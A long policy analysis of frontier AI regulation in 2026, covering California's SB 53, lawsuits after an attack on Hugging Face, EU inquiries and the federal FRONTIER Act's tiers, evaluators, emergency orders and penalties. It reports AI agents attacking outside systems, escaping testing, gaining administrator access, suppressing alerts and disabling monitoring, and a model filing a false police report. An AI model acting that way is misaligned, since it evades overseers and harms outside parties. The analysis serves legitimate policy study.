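The July attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap. SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and it defines four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.
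- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth definition could plausibly apply, and lawyers could argue about each part of it. California law may therefore not have required OpenAI to report one of the most serious AI incidents on record.

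OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits this description. In August 2025, OpenAI had instead wanted California to accept federal or European commitments as sufficient.

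Another discovery at OpenAI comes closer to the fourth definition. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A prosecutor would still have to show deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

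People outside California's government can't easily count the reports that developers have filed, because SB 53 keeps them out of the public record. The Office of Emergency Services is due to start publishing anonymous summaries in January 2027. New York's first annual report is due in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

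### California turns to older laws

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and then demanded documents from OpenAI. He announced the demand in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), where he said that developers had a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release.

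The California Attorney General sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, not SB 53. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, which are activities that endanger or disturb a whole community.

The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, after removing the safeguards it puts on its public products. It says that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In a separate incident, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

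The older laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53, which provides for civil fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press. The older laws also do not depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

OpenAI's voluntary promises form part of the case against it. The company had told the public that it tested models under strict control, and the state alleges that such statements were misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Even when a promise is unenforceable, a false assurance can break a law against deceptive business practices. If the state wins on this point, companies will have more reason to keep their promises but also more reason to make fewer of them, a weakness similar to that of SB 53.

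OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. It points to the technical and independent reports it published after the attack, and says it has cooperated with Bonta's office. The state disputes that OpenAI has cooperated, saying the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court had ruled on these claims by early December.

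Four days before the state sued, four non-profit groups filed a broader case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its examples include an attempt to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so private groups have to use another law. If the four groups won an order against all five defendants, a judge would impose a common duty on nearly every leading Western developer before Congress did.

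### Brussels asks questions

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. It asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies. She later said that the companies had replied, and that the questions covered how they monitor models after release and use outside experts to test them.

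ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further, more specific questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, which imposed a legal duty to report that may not have existed in California.

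Even so, the Commission lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A duty to report incidents does not help when the developer has not noticed an attack. To cover such attacks, the law would also have to require the monitoring that OpenAI now wants California to add.

OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's latest questions on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to begin in December or January. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission had imposed no penalty on either company.

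The Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which would complicate an investigation. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that their agents were still being tested. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce the risks from developing a systemic-risk model, as well as from selling it. If the companies are right, the Act has the same gap as any law that applies only after a model is released.

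Politics may also slow the Commission. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and these cases would concern two of the best known.

### The same companies before and after

xAI offers one comparison. Its late safety report on Grok 4, in August 2025, followed criticism from researchers at rival companies. But the AI Act's duties also began to apply on 2 August, days after xAI had agreed to the code's safety chapter. The timing fits either explanation. The European rules required xAI to document its tests for the regulator, however, and not to publish the results, so they cannot fully account for a public report.

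A company can accept a legal code without becoming more open. Mistral signed the whole European code, but by June 2026 it had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul. It may have sent one to the AI Office, where the public would not see it.

SB 53 led Anthropic to write a separate framework to comply with it. But less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its general pledge to pause. The law would not have prevented this even if the pledge had been in Anthropic's SB 53 framework, because a developer may weaken its framework at any time as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

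The flow of information to governments has probably changed more. Wang and colleagues found that by the end of 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government. By the autumn of 2026, developers had to report serious incidents to the EU, and the companies that its AI Office questioned had answered. The duty applied whether or not a company wanted to share information, although the California suit suggests that a company can answer a regulator without disclosing much.

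OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face more than six months after SB 53 came into force and almost a year after the AI Act's duties began. Neither law prevented the attack, but both may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how OpenAI would have run its tests without them. The pauses and new safeguards that followed do not show that the laws worked, because the attack itself gave the company strong reasons to act.

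By early December, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for four months. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. There was no publicly known fine or order against a frontier developer under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The American government halted the release of an Anthropic model in June, but it used national security powers.

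The lack of fines could mean that the companies complied, that their frameworks were too vague to break, or that officials were still gathering evidence. Incident counts will be just as hard to interpret, because a company that monitors its agents more closely will find and report more misconduct even if the agents behave better. Illinois's audits should give clearer evidence from 2028. Auditors will be able to compare a developer's conduct with its framework each year, and outsiders will be able to see whether the framework became stricter or looser after the audits began.

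## How a single federal law would bind every US frontier developer

The state laws and Europe's AI Act give each company several regulators, with different definitions and deadlines. A federal statute could put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI under one American regulator. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the US House on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party.

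Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it to continue. Republican support would still matter then for overriding a veto. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In November Trahan announced a change to the bill's treatment of state laws without releasing the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

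### Who counts as a frontier developer

Under the July text, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California's law. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

The bill then sorts these companies into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates. The test is repeated on the first day of every month. A large frontier developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. A very large one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Companies in the upper tiers also have all the duties of the tiers below.

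The table applies these tests to four invented companies.

| | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Largest training run | Position under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | $20 billion | $30 billion | Above 10²⁶ | Very large frontier developer |
| Firm B | $200 million | $2 billion | Above 10²⁶ | Large frontier developer |
| Firm C | $10 million | $3 billion | Above 10²⁶ | Frontier developer, lowest tier |
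| Firm D | Any amount | Any amount | 9 × 10²⁵ | Outside the bill |

Firm C spends 50% more than Firm B and may well have the more capable model, but it has fewer duties because it sells almost nothing. It would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $30 billion instead of $3 billion, because a company has to pass both the revenue and spending tests to move up. Investors could finance such a company for years while it kept its models for its own research, and the incidents of 2026 showed that a model can do damage before anyone sells it.

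King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but calls this a loophole. He wants Congress to treat a company as very large if it meets either test. That would cover a laboratory that had spent $10 billion without earning anything. It would not cover Firm C, which has spent only $3 billion, unless Congress made the same change to the middle tier.

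Firm D would owe nothing under the bill, however capable its model turned out to be. This gap could widen because the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run most of the scheme, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability, a model that now takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations would take 8 × 10²⁵ and fall outside the law. King suggests letting the Under Secretary move the threshold in either direction. He would also let Commerce apply the law to any model that scored high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

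The sponsors deliberately kept the bill's coverage narrow. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill concerns only the handful of companies that build the most powerful models and leaves startups alone.

The bill would treat the current leaders almost equally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would almost certainly be in the top tier, and xAI probably would be too, if SpaceX's revenue counts. A court might have to decide whether the definition of an affiliate includes a company that another owns directly, because it mentions only control "through an intermediary".

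### Reports, frameworks and audits

Every frontier developer, including Firm C, would have to publish a report when it released a new or substantially changed model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk under the developer's safety framework. Firm C would not need a framework, so it might have little to report about risk. If it never released its model, it would not have to publish a report.

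Firm C would still have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. If people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

The federal bill defines an incident more broadly than California's SB 53, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The federal bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, although the bill does not define "loss of control" and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute that. OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so under the bill its report would have been due by 23 July.

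The bill would keep the reports confidential, although Erin Houchin, another Republican co-sponsor, said that day that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The Under Secretary would give Congress only anonymous totals, starting by January 2028. State attorneys general could receive the reports if they opted in.

Large developers such as Firm B would also have to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model is dangerous, whether to release it and whether to use it internally. California lets each company write its own framework without approval, which gives companies an incentive to make promises that are easy to keep. The federal bill directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements within 180 days, so a vague framework could break the law from the start if those requirements were demanding enough. As in California, a company could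 later weaken its framework if it published its reasons within 30 days, but it could not go below the federal minimum.

An outside auditor would check every year whether the company had followed its framework. The company could choose and pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The government could then learn of a model's risks months before its release.

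Finally, large developers would have to register and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model. This falls short of a licence, because the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a proper registration.

### Licensed evaluators for the largest companies

An auditor can report that Firm B kept its promises without judging whether they were good enough. King compares this to a professor who glances at an essay to check that the student answered the question. Judging the essay's argument takes longer, and the bill requires that kind of judgment only for very large developers such as Firm A.

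Each of these companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), an evaluator with a federal licence. To get the licence, the evaluator would have to submit its tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate and the evaluator independent of the AI industry. An IVO would have a legal right to whatever access it reasonably needed, including to the developer's unredacted records and staff, whereas OpenAI's assessors in 2026 had to accept the access the company offered. The IVO would disclose any limit on its access in its report.

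The IVO reports at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate over a draft that officials have not seen. If the report finds a weakness, the company has 14 days to say what it will do. The IVO has another seven days to judge whether the response is enough, and the company must send that judgement to the Under Secretary by day 30. If new evidence undermines an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to report again.

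The IVO has to decide whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and had a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the model would pass, as it would at any chance below 5%. The definition sets no upper limit on the danger. It also lets benefits to customers offset risks to people who never use the model.

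A company could be slow to act on a poor assessment. The bill would fine companies for refusing access or failing to respond to the IVO, but it has no specific fine for failing to correct a weakness the assessment found. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory. The next step in the bill itself is an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but asked for more ways to make companies correct weaknesses early.

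The company also chooses its own IVO. King expects competition to improve the work, because no developer wants an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer might also prefer one that asks fewer questions. Under the bill, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had pointed out the problem and the company had ignored it. Because catastrophes are rare, a lenient IVO could keep its licence for years before anyone discovered its mistakes. Victims could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, though this protection would make it possible for small research organisations to take on the work.

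### From a warning to an order to stop

If an IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and its use inside the company. Suppose that on 1 March an IVO concludes that Firm A's new model could, without supervision, carry out a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. Events might run as follows:

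- By 4 March, the IVO tells the Secretary.
- On 5 March, the Secretary makes a provisional order to suspend the model. The Secretary must normally let the company respond and fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger leaves no time.
- By 15 March, Firm A may apply for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision, and must show that the evidence supports the order.
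- On 19 April, after 45 days, the provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it.
- If the Secretary makes a final order on 18 April, it lapses on 17 July, after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only after a new finding based on the facts at the time.

The model could therefore be out of use for up to 135 days before the first renewal. No court could review the evidence for the provisional order until the Secretary had made a final one, although Firm A could argue at any time that the law itself was unconstitutional. Once the order was final, Firm A could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The order would normally stay in force during the case, and the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

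This speed is useful if a model is already attacking hospitals, but it also lets a political appointee stop a company for six weeks before a judge reviews the reasons. To limit abuse, the bill requires the Secretary to tell Congress about each order within three days, state the conditions for lifting it, and lift it once the risk has passed. A second provisional order requires materially different facts. But a hearing officer appointed by the Secretary may run the company's first hearing, so the early checks are mostly internal.

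The bill would bar all federal officials from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If a future administration halted a model on national security grounds, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's in June, a court would have to decide whether the administration was really acting on catastrophic risk and had bypassed the bill's procedure.

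Emergency orders apply to all three tiers, so the Secretary could stop Firm C as well as Firm A. But Firm C would have no IVO to warn of danger, no auditor and no duty to send quarterly summaries. The Secretary would probably have to rely on Firm C's incident reports or a tip from its staff.

The FRONTIER Act would give the leading developers the same duties to disclose and assess risks, but each would still decide how fast to build its next model, without the common pace that Gan modelled. If Firm A had to stop, its competitors could continue unless their own models presented an imminent danger.

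### What a violation would cost

A company that breaks the rules on reports, frameworks, audits or IVOs would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as another violation. Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who wilfully ignored such an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. That is about $178 million a day. The table compares the maximum penalties for a single violation with that daily figure and with the average daily revenue of the three invented companies that the bill covers.

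| | Revenue per day | $1 million penalty | $10 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at the July rate | $178 million | 0.6% of revenue | 5.6% of revenue |
| Firm A | $18 million | 5.5% | 55% |
| Firm B | $183,000 | 5.5 times revenue | 55 times revenue |
| Firm C | $9,000 | 110 times revenue | 1,100 times revenue |

The same fine is therefore trivial for the company that can do the most damage but crushing for a small one. Firm C looks less fragile when the fine is compared with its spending, which averages $2.7 million a day, but a fine of $1 million a day would still seriously drain its investors' money.

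If Anthropic could raise its revenue by 5% by releasing a model before finishing the tests in its framework, the early release would bring in $8.9 million a day. A single penalty of $1 million a day would not deter it, even if it was certain to pay. To deter it, the government would need to prove nine separate violations, or 18 if the company had only an even chance of being punished. A careless release might well break several duties at once, such as those to follow the framework and to report accurately on the model, but probably not 18.

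Revenue overstates what the company would gain, since running a model is expensive. The comparison also leaves out the bill's injunctions. The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could ask a court to order a company to obey, so the company could not simply pay $1 million a day to skip its audits.

An order to stop could cost far more than the fines. If one model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, a 45-day suspension would cost about $4 billion, compared with $45 million for a $1 million daily penalty over the same period. A full 135-day suspension would cost about $12 billion. Some customers would switch to the company's older models, reducing the loss, but others might leave permanently for a rival. The threat of prison also affects executives personally, whereas shareholders pay a corporate fine.

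So the bill would most strongly deter a company from letting a model become an imminent danger, and from defying the government if one did. It would do less to deter ordinary corner-cutting, such as filing a report late or running a superficial test, because the Secretary could not stop a model for that alone. Europe relies more on large fines. Under the AI Act, a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover could reach $1.95 billion for a company with revenue of $65 billion. A penalty of $1 million a day would take more than five years to reach that sum.

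### What Anthropic and OpenAI want Congress to pass

The two companies that have said the most about federal law disagree about who should be able to stop a model. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, and Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days later. In October, Politico published Anthropic's private draft of a federal bill. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft put the June proposals into legislative form, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. However, the draft differs from the framework in important ways.

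| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October | OpenAI's blueprint, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Those above 10²⁵ operations with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual research spending | Developers of the most powerful models | Developers of the most capable models, with no figures |
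| Evaluators | Licensed IVOs for the top tier, auditors for the upper two | At least one independent evaluator, perhaps with a licence | Evaluators that register with Commerce and vouch for themselves | A government centre before release, plus private auditors |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | An agency or a court, depending on the option Congress chooses | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Nobody |
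| Checks on the official | Time limits, written reasons, a hearing and later court review | A choice of safeguards, including court approval and a closed list of violations | The judge decides everything afresh | The evaluator can only advise, and must meet a deadline |

Anthropic's June test for coverage would sort the invented companies differently. Firm C averages exactly $1 billion a year in development spending, so if its spending was rising, Anthropic's rules would apply to it in full. Firm B averages $667 million a year in spending and $67 million in revenue, so it would not be covered. Firm D's training run is nine times the June threshold, so it would be covered if its spending or revenue was high enough. The June test closes the FRONTIER Act's gap for companies without a product but exempts some companies that the Act covers.

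In June Anthropic also worried that developers would look for the easiest evaluator. It suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and that a common fund could pay them. Under the October draft, a company could still hire whichever evaluator it liked, and evaluators would certify their own fitness. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors under such a law to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

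The draft would also make it much harder to block a model. In June Anthropic described court approval as one of several possible safeguards, but the draft requires it. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The judge would give no special weight to the views of Commerce or the independent evaluators.

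The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The test would favour the biggest companies, because the more a model earned, the more its developer would lose from a suspension and the stronger its argument against one would be.

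Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved. The suspension the government ordered in June lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last more than twice as long without a court reviewing the evidence. Hashim thinks the company let its experience of the suspension outweigh its concern for safety. He notes that the draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so every stronger rule would have to come from Congress.

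The draft also drew some praise. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier developers had, though he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim prefers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates research. Within days of the backlash, Anthropic told legislators that it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In his essay six weeks later, Amodei called for embedded evaluators and a speed limit, so the October draft may no longer cover everything the company wants.

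OpenAI's blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the most capable models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and already tests models when their developers agree. A company could not release such a model until CAISI had evaluated it or missed its deadline. But CAISI could only recommend changes. The company would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

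In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology think tank, Khan (2026) describes this as closer to advice than to a mandatory test. The deadline weakens it further, because an overworked agency would let models through untested. Khan suggests allowing a limited extension. She accepts that the design avoids making one official a censor. OpenAI also wants companies to remain liable for severe harm, but Khan points out that suing after a catastrophe does not undo it.

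### Methods and evaluators that do not yet exist

The Institute for Security + Technology makes a more basic criticism, that OpenAI's plan depends on evaluation methods and evaluators that don't yet exist. There is no agreed way to measure how close a company is to building AI that improves itself, or how likely people are to lose control of a model. Even tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons lack a common standard. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the companies, which would give those companies a say in what counts as dangerous.

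Agreeing on definitions could also take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, Khan observes, officials had still not settled which incidents it covered. The term "loss of control" in the FRONTIER Act could lead to a similar dispute.

The shortage of evaluators affects the FRONTIER Act at least as much as OpenAI's blueprint. The Under Secretary may license an IVO only after finding that every part of its plan is adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. If the science cannot yet support that finding, an honest official will have to refuse the licence. The duty to hire an IVO begins only once one with room for new clients has been licensed, so the top tier would then have no more oversight than the middle one. A less careful official could approve a weak plan, which would leave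 companies with favourable reports that meant little.

Even if the science were ready, the timetable would be slow. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027. The Under Secretary would have until 28 August to write the main rules, and large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If the first suitable IVO received its licence that day, Firm A could wait until 1 March 2029 to hire it. The first assessment might not arrive until September 2029, three years after Amodei gave a warning about the following 6 to 12 months.

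Congress could shorten this by having government staff do the first assessments. Khan notes that private certification makes sense where a government has too many companies to inspect, but that there are only about five frontier developers. Government evaluators would not depend on the companies for fees and could use classified information about weapons. But they would be hard to recruit, since most people with the right skills work for the developers and earn far more there. Khan also warns that hiring them would require rules against conflicts of interest.

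An earlier draft of the Obernolte and Trahan legislation would have given CAISI $100 million a year. Khan thinks CAISI would then be limited mainly by its supply of expert staff and secure computers, since testing a model takes much less computing power than training one. The FRONTIER Act gives CAISI no formal role, but King wants Congress to invest heavily in it so that it can supply methods that both private evaluators and officials trust.

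Under the bill's emergency powers, the Secretary could suspend a model from the day the bill became law, and could make a provisional order before anyone had prepared a technical assessment. For about the first two years, the government would therefore have its strongest power without the licensed evaluators meant to warn it when that power was needed. Early funding for CAISI would help most in this period, because the Secretary would otherwise depend largely on the companies' own reports.

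## One national rule or a federal minimum

The FRONTIER Act would give the five American developers a single set of rules only if it displaced the state laws they already obey. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. If Congress did not mention state laws on frontier AI, most of them would stay in force, and developers would have one more law to follow.

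### One audit a year or two

Suppose Congress requires large developers to have an outside audit once a year, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act does, and a state wants audits twice a year. A federal ceiling would stop the state from enforcing the second audit, while a federal floor would allow it. The table shows how often a developer would need an audit under each.

| What the state requires | Under a federal ceiling | Under a federal floor |
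|---|---|---|
| Two audits a year | Once a year | Twice a year |
| One audit every two years | Once a year | Once a year |
| No audits | Once a year | Once a year |

The choice between one national rule and a federal minimum matters only where a state wants to require more than Congress does. A federal minimum can also cause duplication. If the state's auditor did not qualify under the federal rules, the developer might need three audits a year, unless Congress let one audit meet both state and federal requirements.

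In the race between developers, it matters more that rivals have the same duties than that states have the same laws. The five companies all sell across the country, so if a large state required two audits, all five would need them and none would fall behind the others. A federal minimum therefore protects a careful company from a hasty rival just as well as a single national rule does, provided that the stricter state law covers every serious competitor. The case for a single national rule rests instead on the cost of following several laws and on the objection that one state's legislators should not make policy for the whole country.

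### Attempts to stop the states

The first attempts to displace state AI laws would have put no federal safety rules in their place. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led a campaign in 2025 for a ten-year moratorium (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In November, Trump asked Republicans to put a ban in the annual defence bill or pass it separately (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025), but Congress did neither.

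Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. It made states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. It also called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard".

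An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the administration could still pressure states. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law that EPIC says drops many safety and testing requirements.

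The administration also pressured Utah, a Republican state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the state's House of Representatives, had introduced HB 286, which resembled California's SB 53 and had similar thresholds for computation and revenue. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan, report incidents to the state within 15 days, and publish a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their popular chatbots. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

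Fiefia's bill passed a House committee without opposition. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable bill", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not stop him from winning, though voters may have had other reasons to choose him.

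In March the White House sent Congress a framework for a national law. The law would displace state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", but would leave states free to enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers. Lennett notes that the framework also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly.

### The June draft and the July bill

Two texts followed, and news reports sometimes confuse them. The first was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. It would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. In July its safety rules, after considerable revision, became the FRONTIER Act, which has no three-year limit.

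| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | Trahan's outline, 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those on how developers build AI models | Those that put new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting | Those less protective than the federal law |
| Duration | Three years | No end date | Bill text not published |
| A stricter state rule on the same subject | Gives way | Gives way | Stands |

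The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that the June draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Congress would write similar duties into federal law, and state attorneys general would help enforce them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft drew no distinction between federalising a law and preempting it. In the same article, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the draft would turn the existing state minimum into a federal maximum.

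The draft's disclosure and audit rules would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States could then have regulated again, but the federal protections would have ended.

The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its ban on state rules is permanent. Section 9(b) of the US House text bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas in the table. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of such laws. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws, so California could presumably continue to sue OpenAI for unfair competition.

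The wording is open to dispute. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they already apply, and developers could answer that the sponsors plainly meant to displace that law. The three areas also do not clearly include direct limits on conduct, such as a state ban on releasing a model that fails a safety test. A state might therefore lose the power to require a second audit but keep the power to ban a dangerous model, unless a court found that the ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

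Section 9 would also leave some companies with no rules of this kind. It protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, but the bill's duties begin only at 10²⁶ operations. Firm D, the invented company whose largest training run fell just below that threshold, would have no such duties under federal law, and no state could make it publish a safety framework.

The same thing could happen to the largest developers for a time. Section 9 would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. If courts accepted that the bill displaced SB 53, California could not enforce its framework rules during that year, and no federal rules would yet have replaced them. Congress could close this gap by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty began.

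### What a single rule would save

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, makes the main economic case for displacing state laws. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that displacing them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He attributes about $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue, assuming that businesses would adopt AI faster without state laws and that the economy would grow as a result. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

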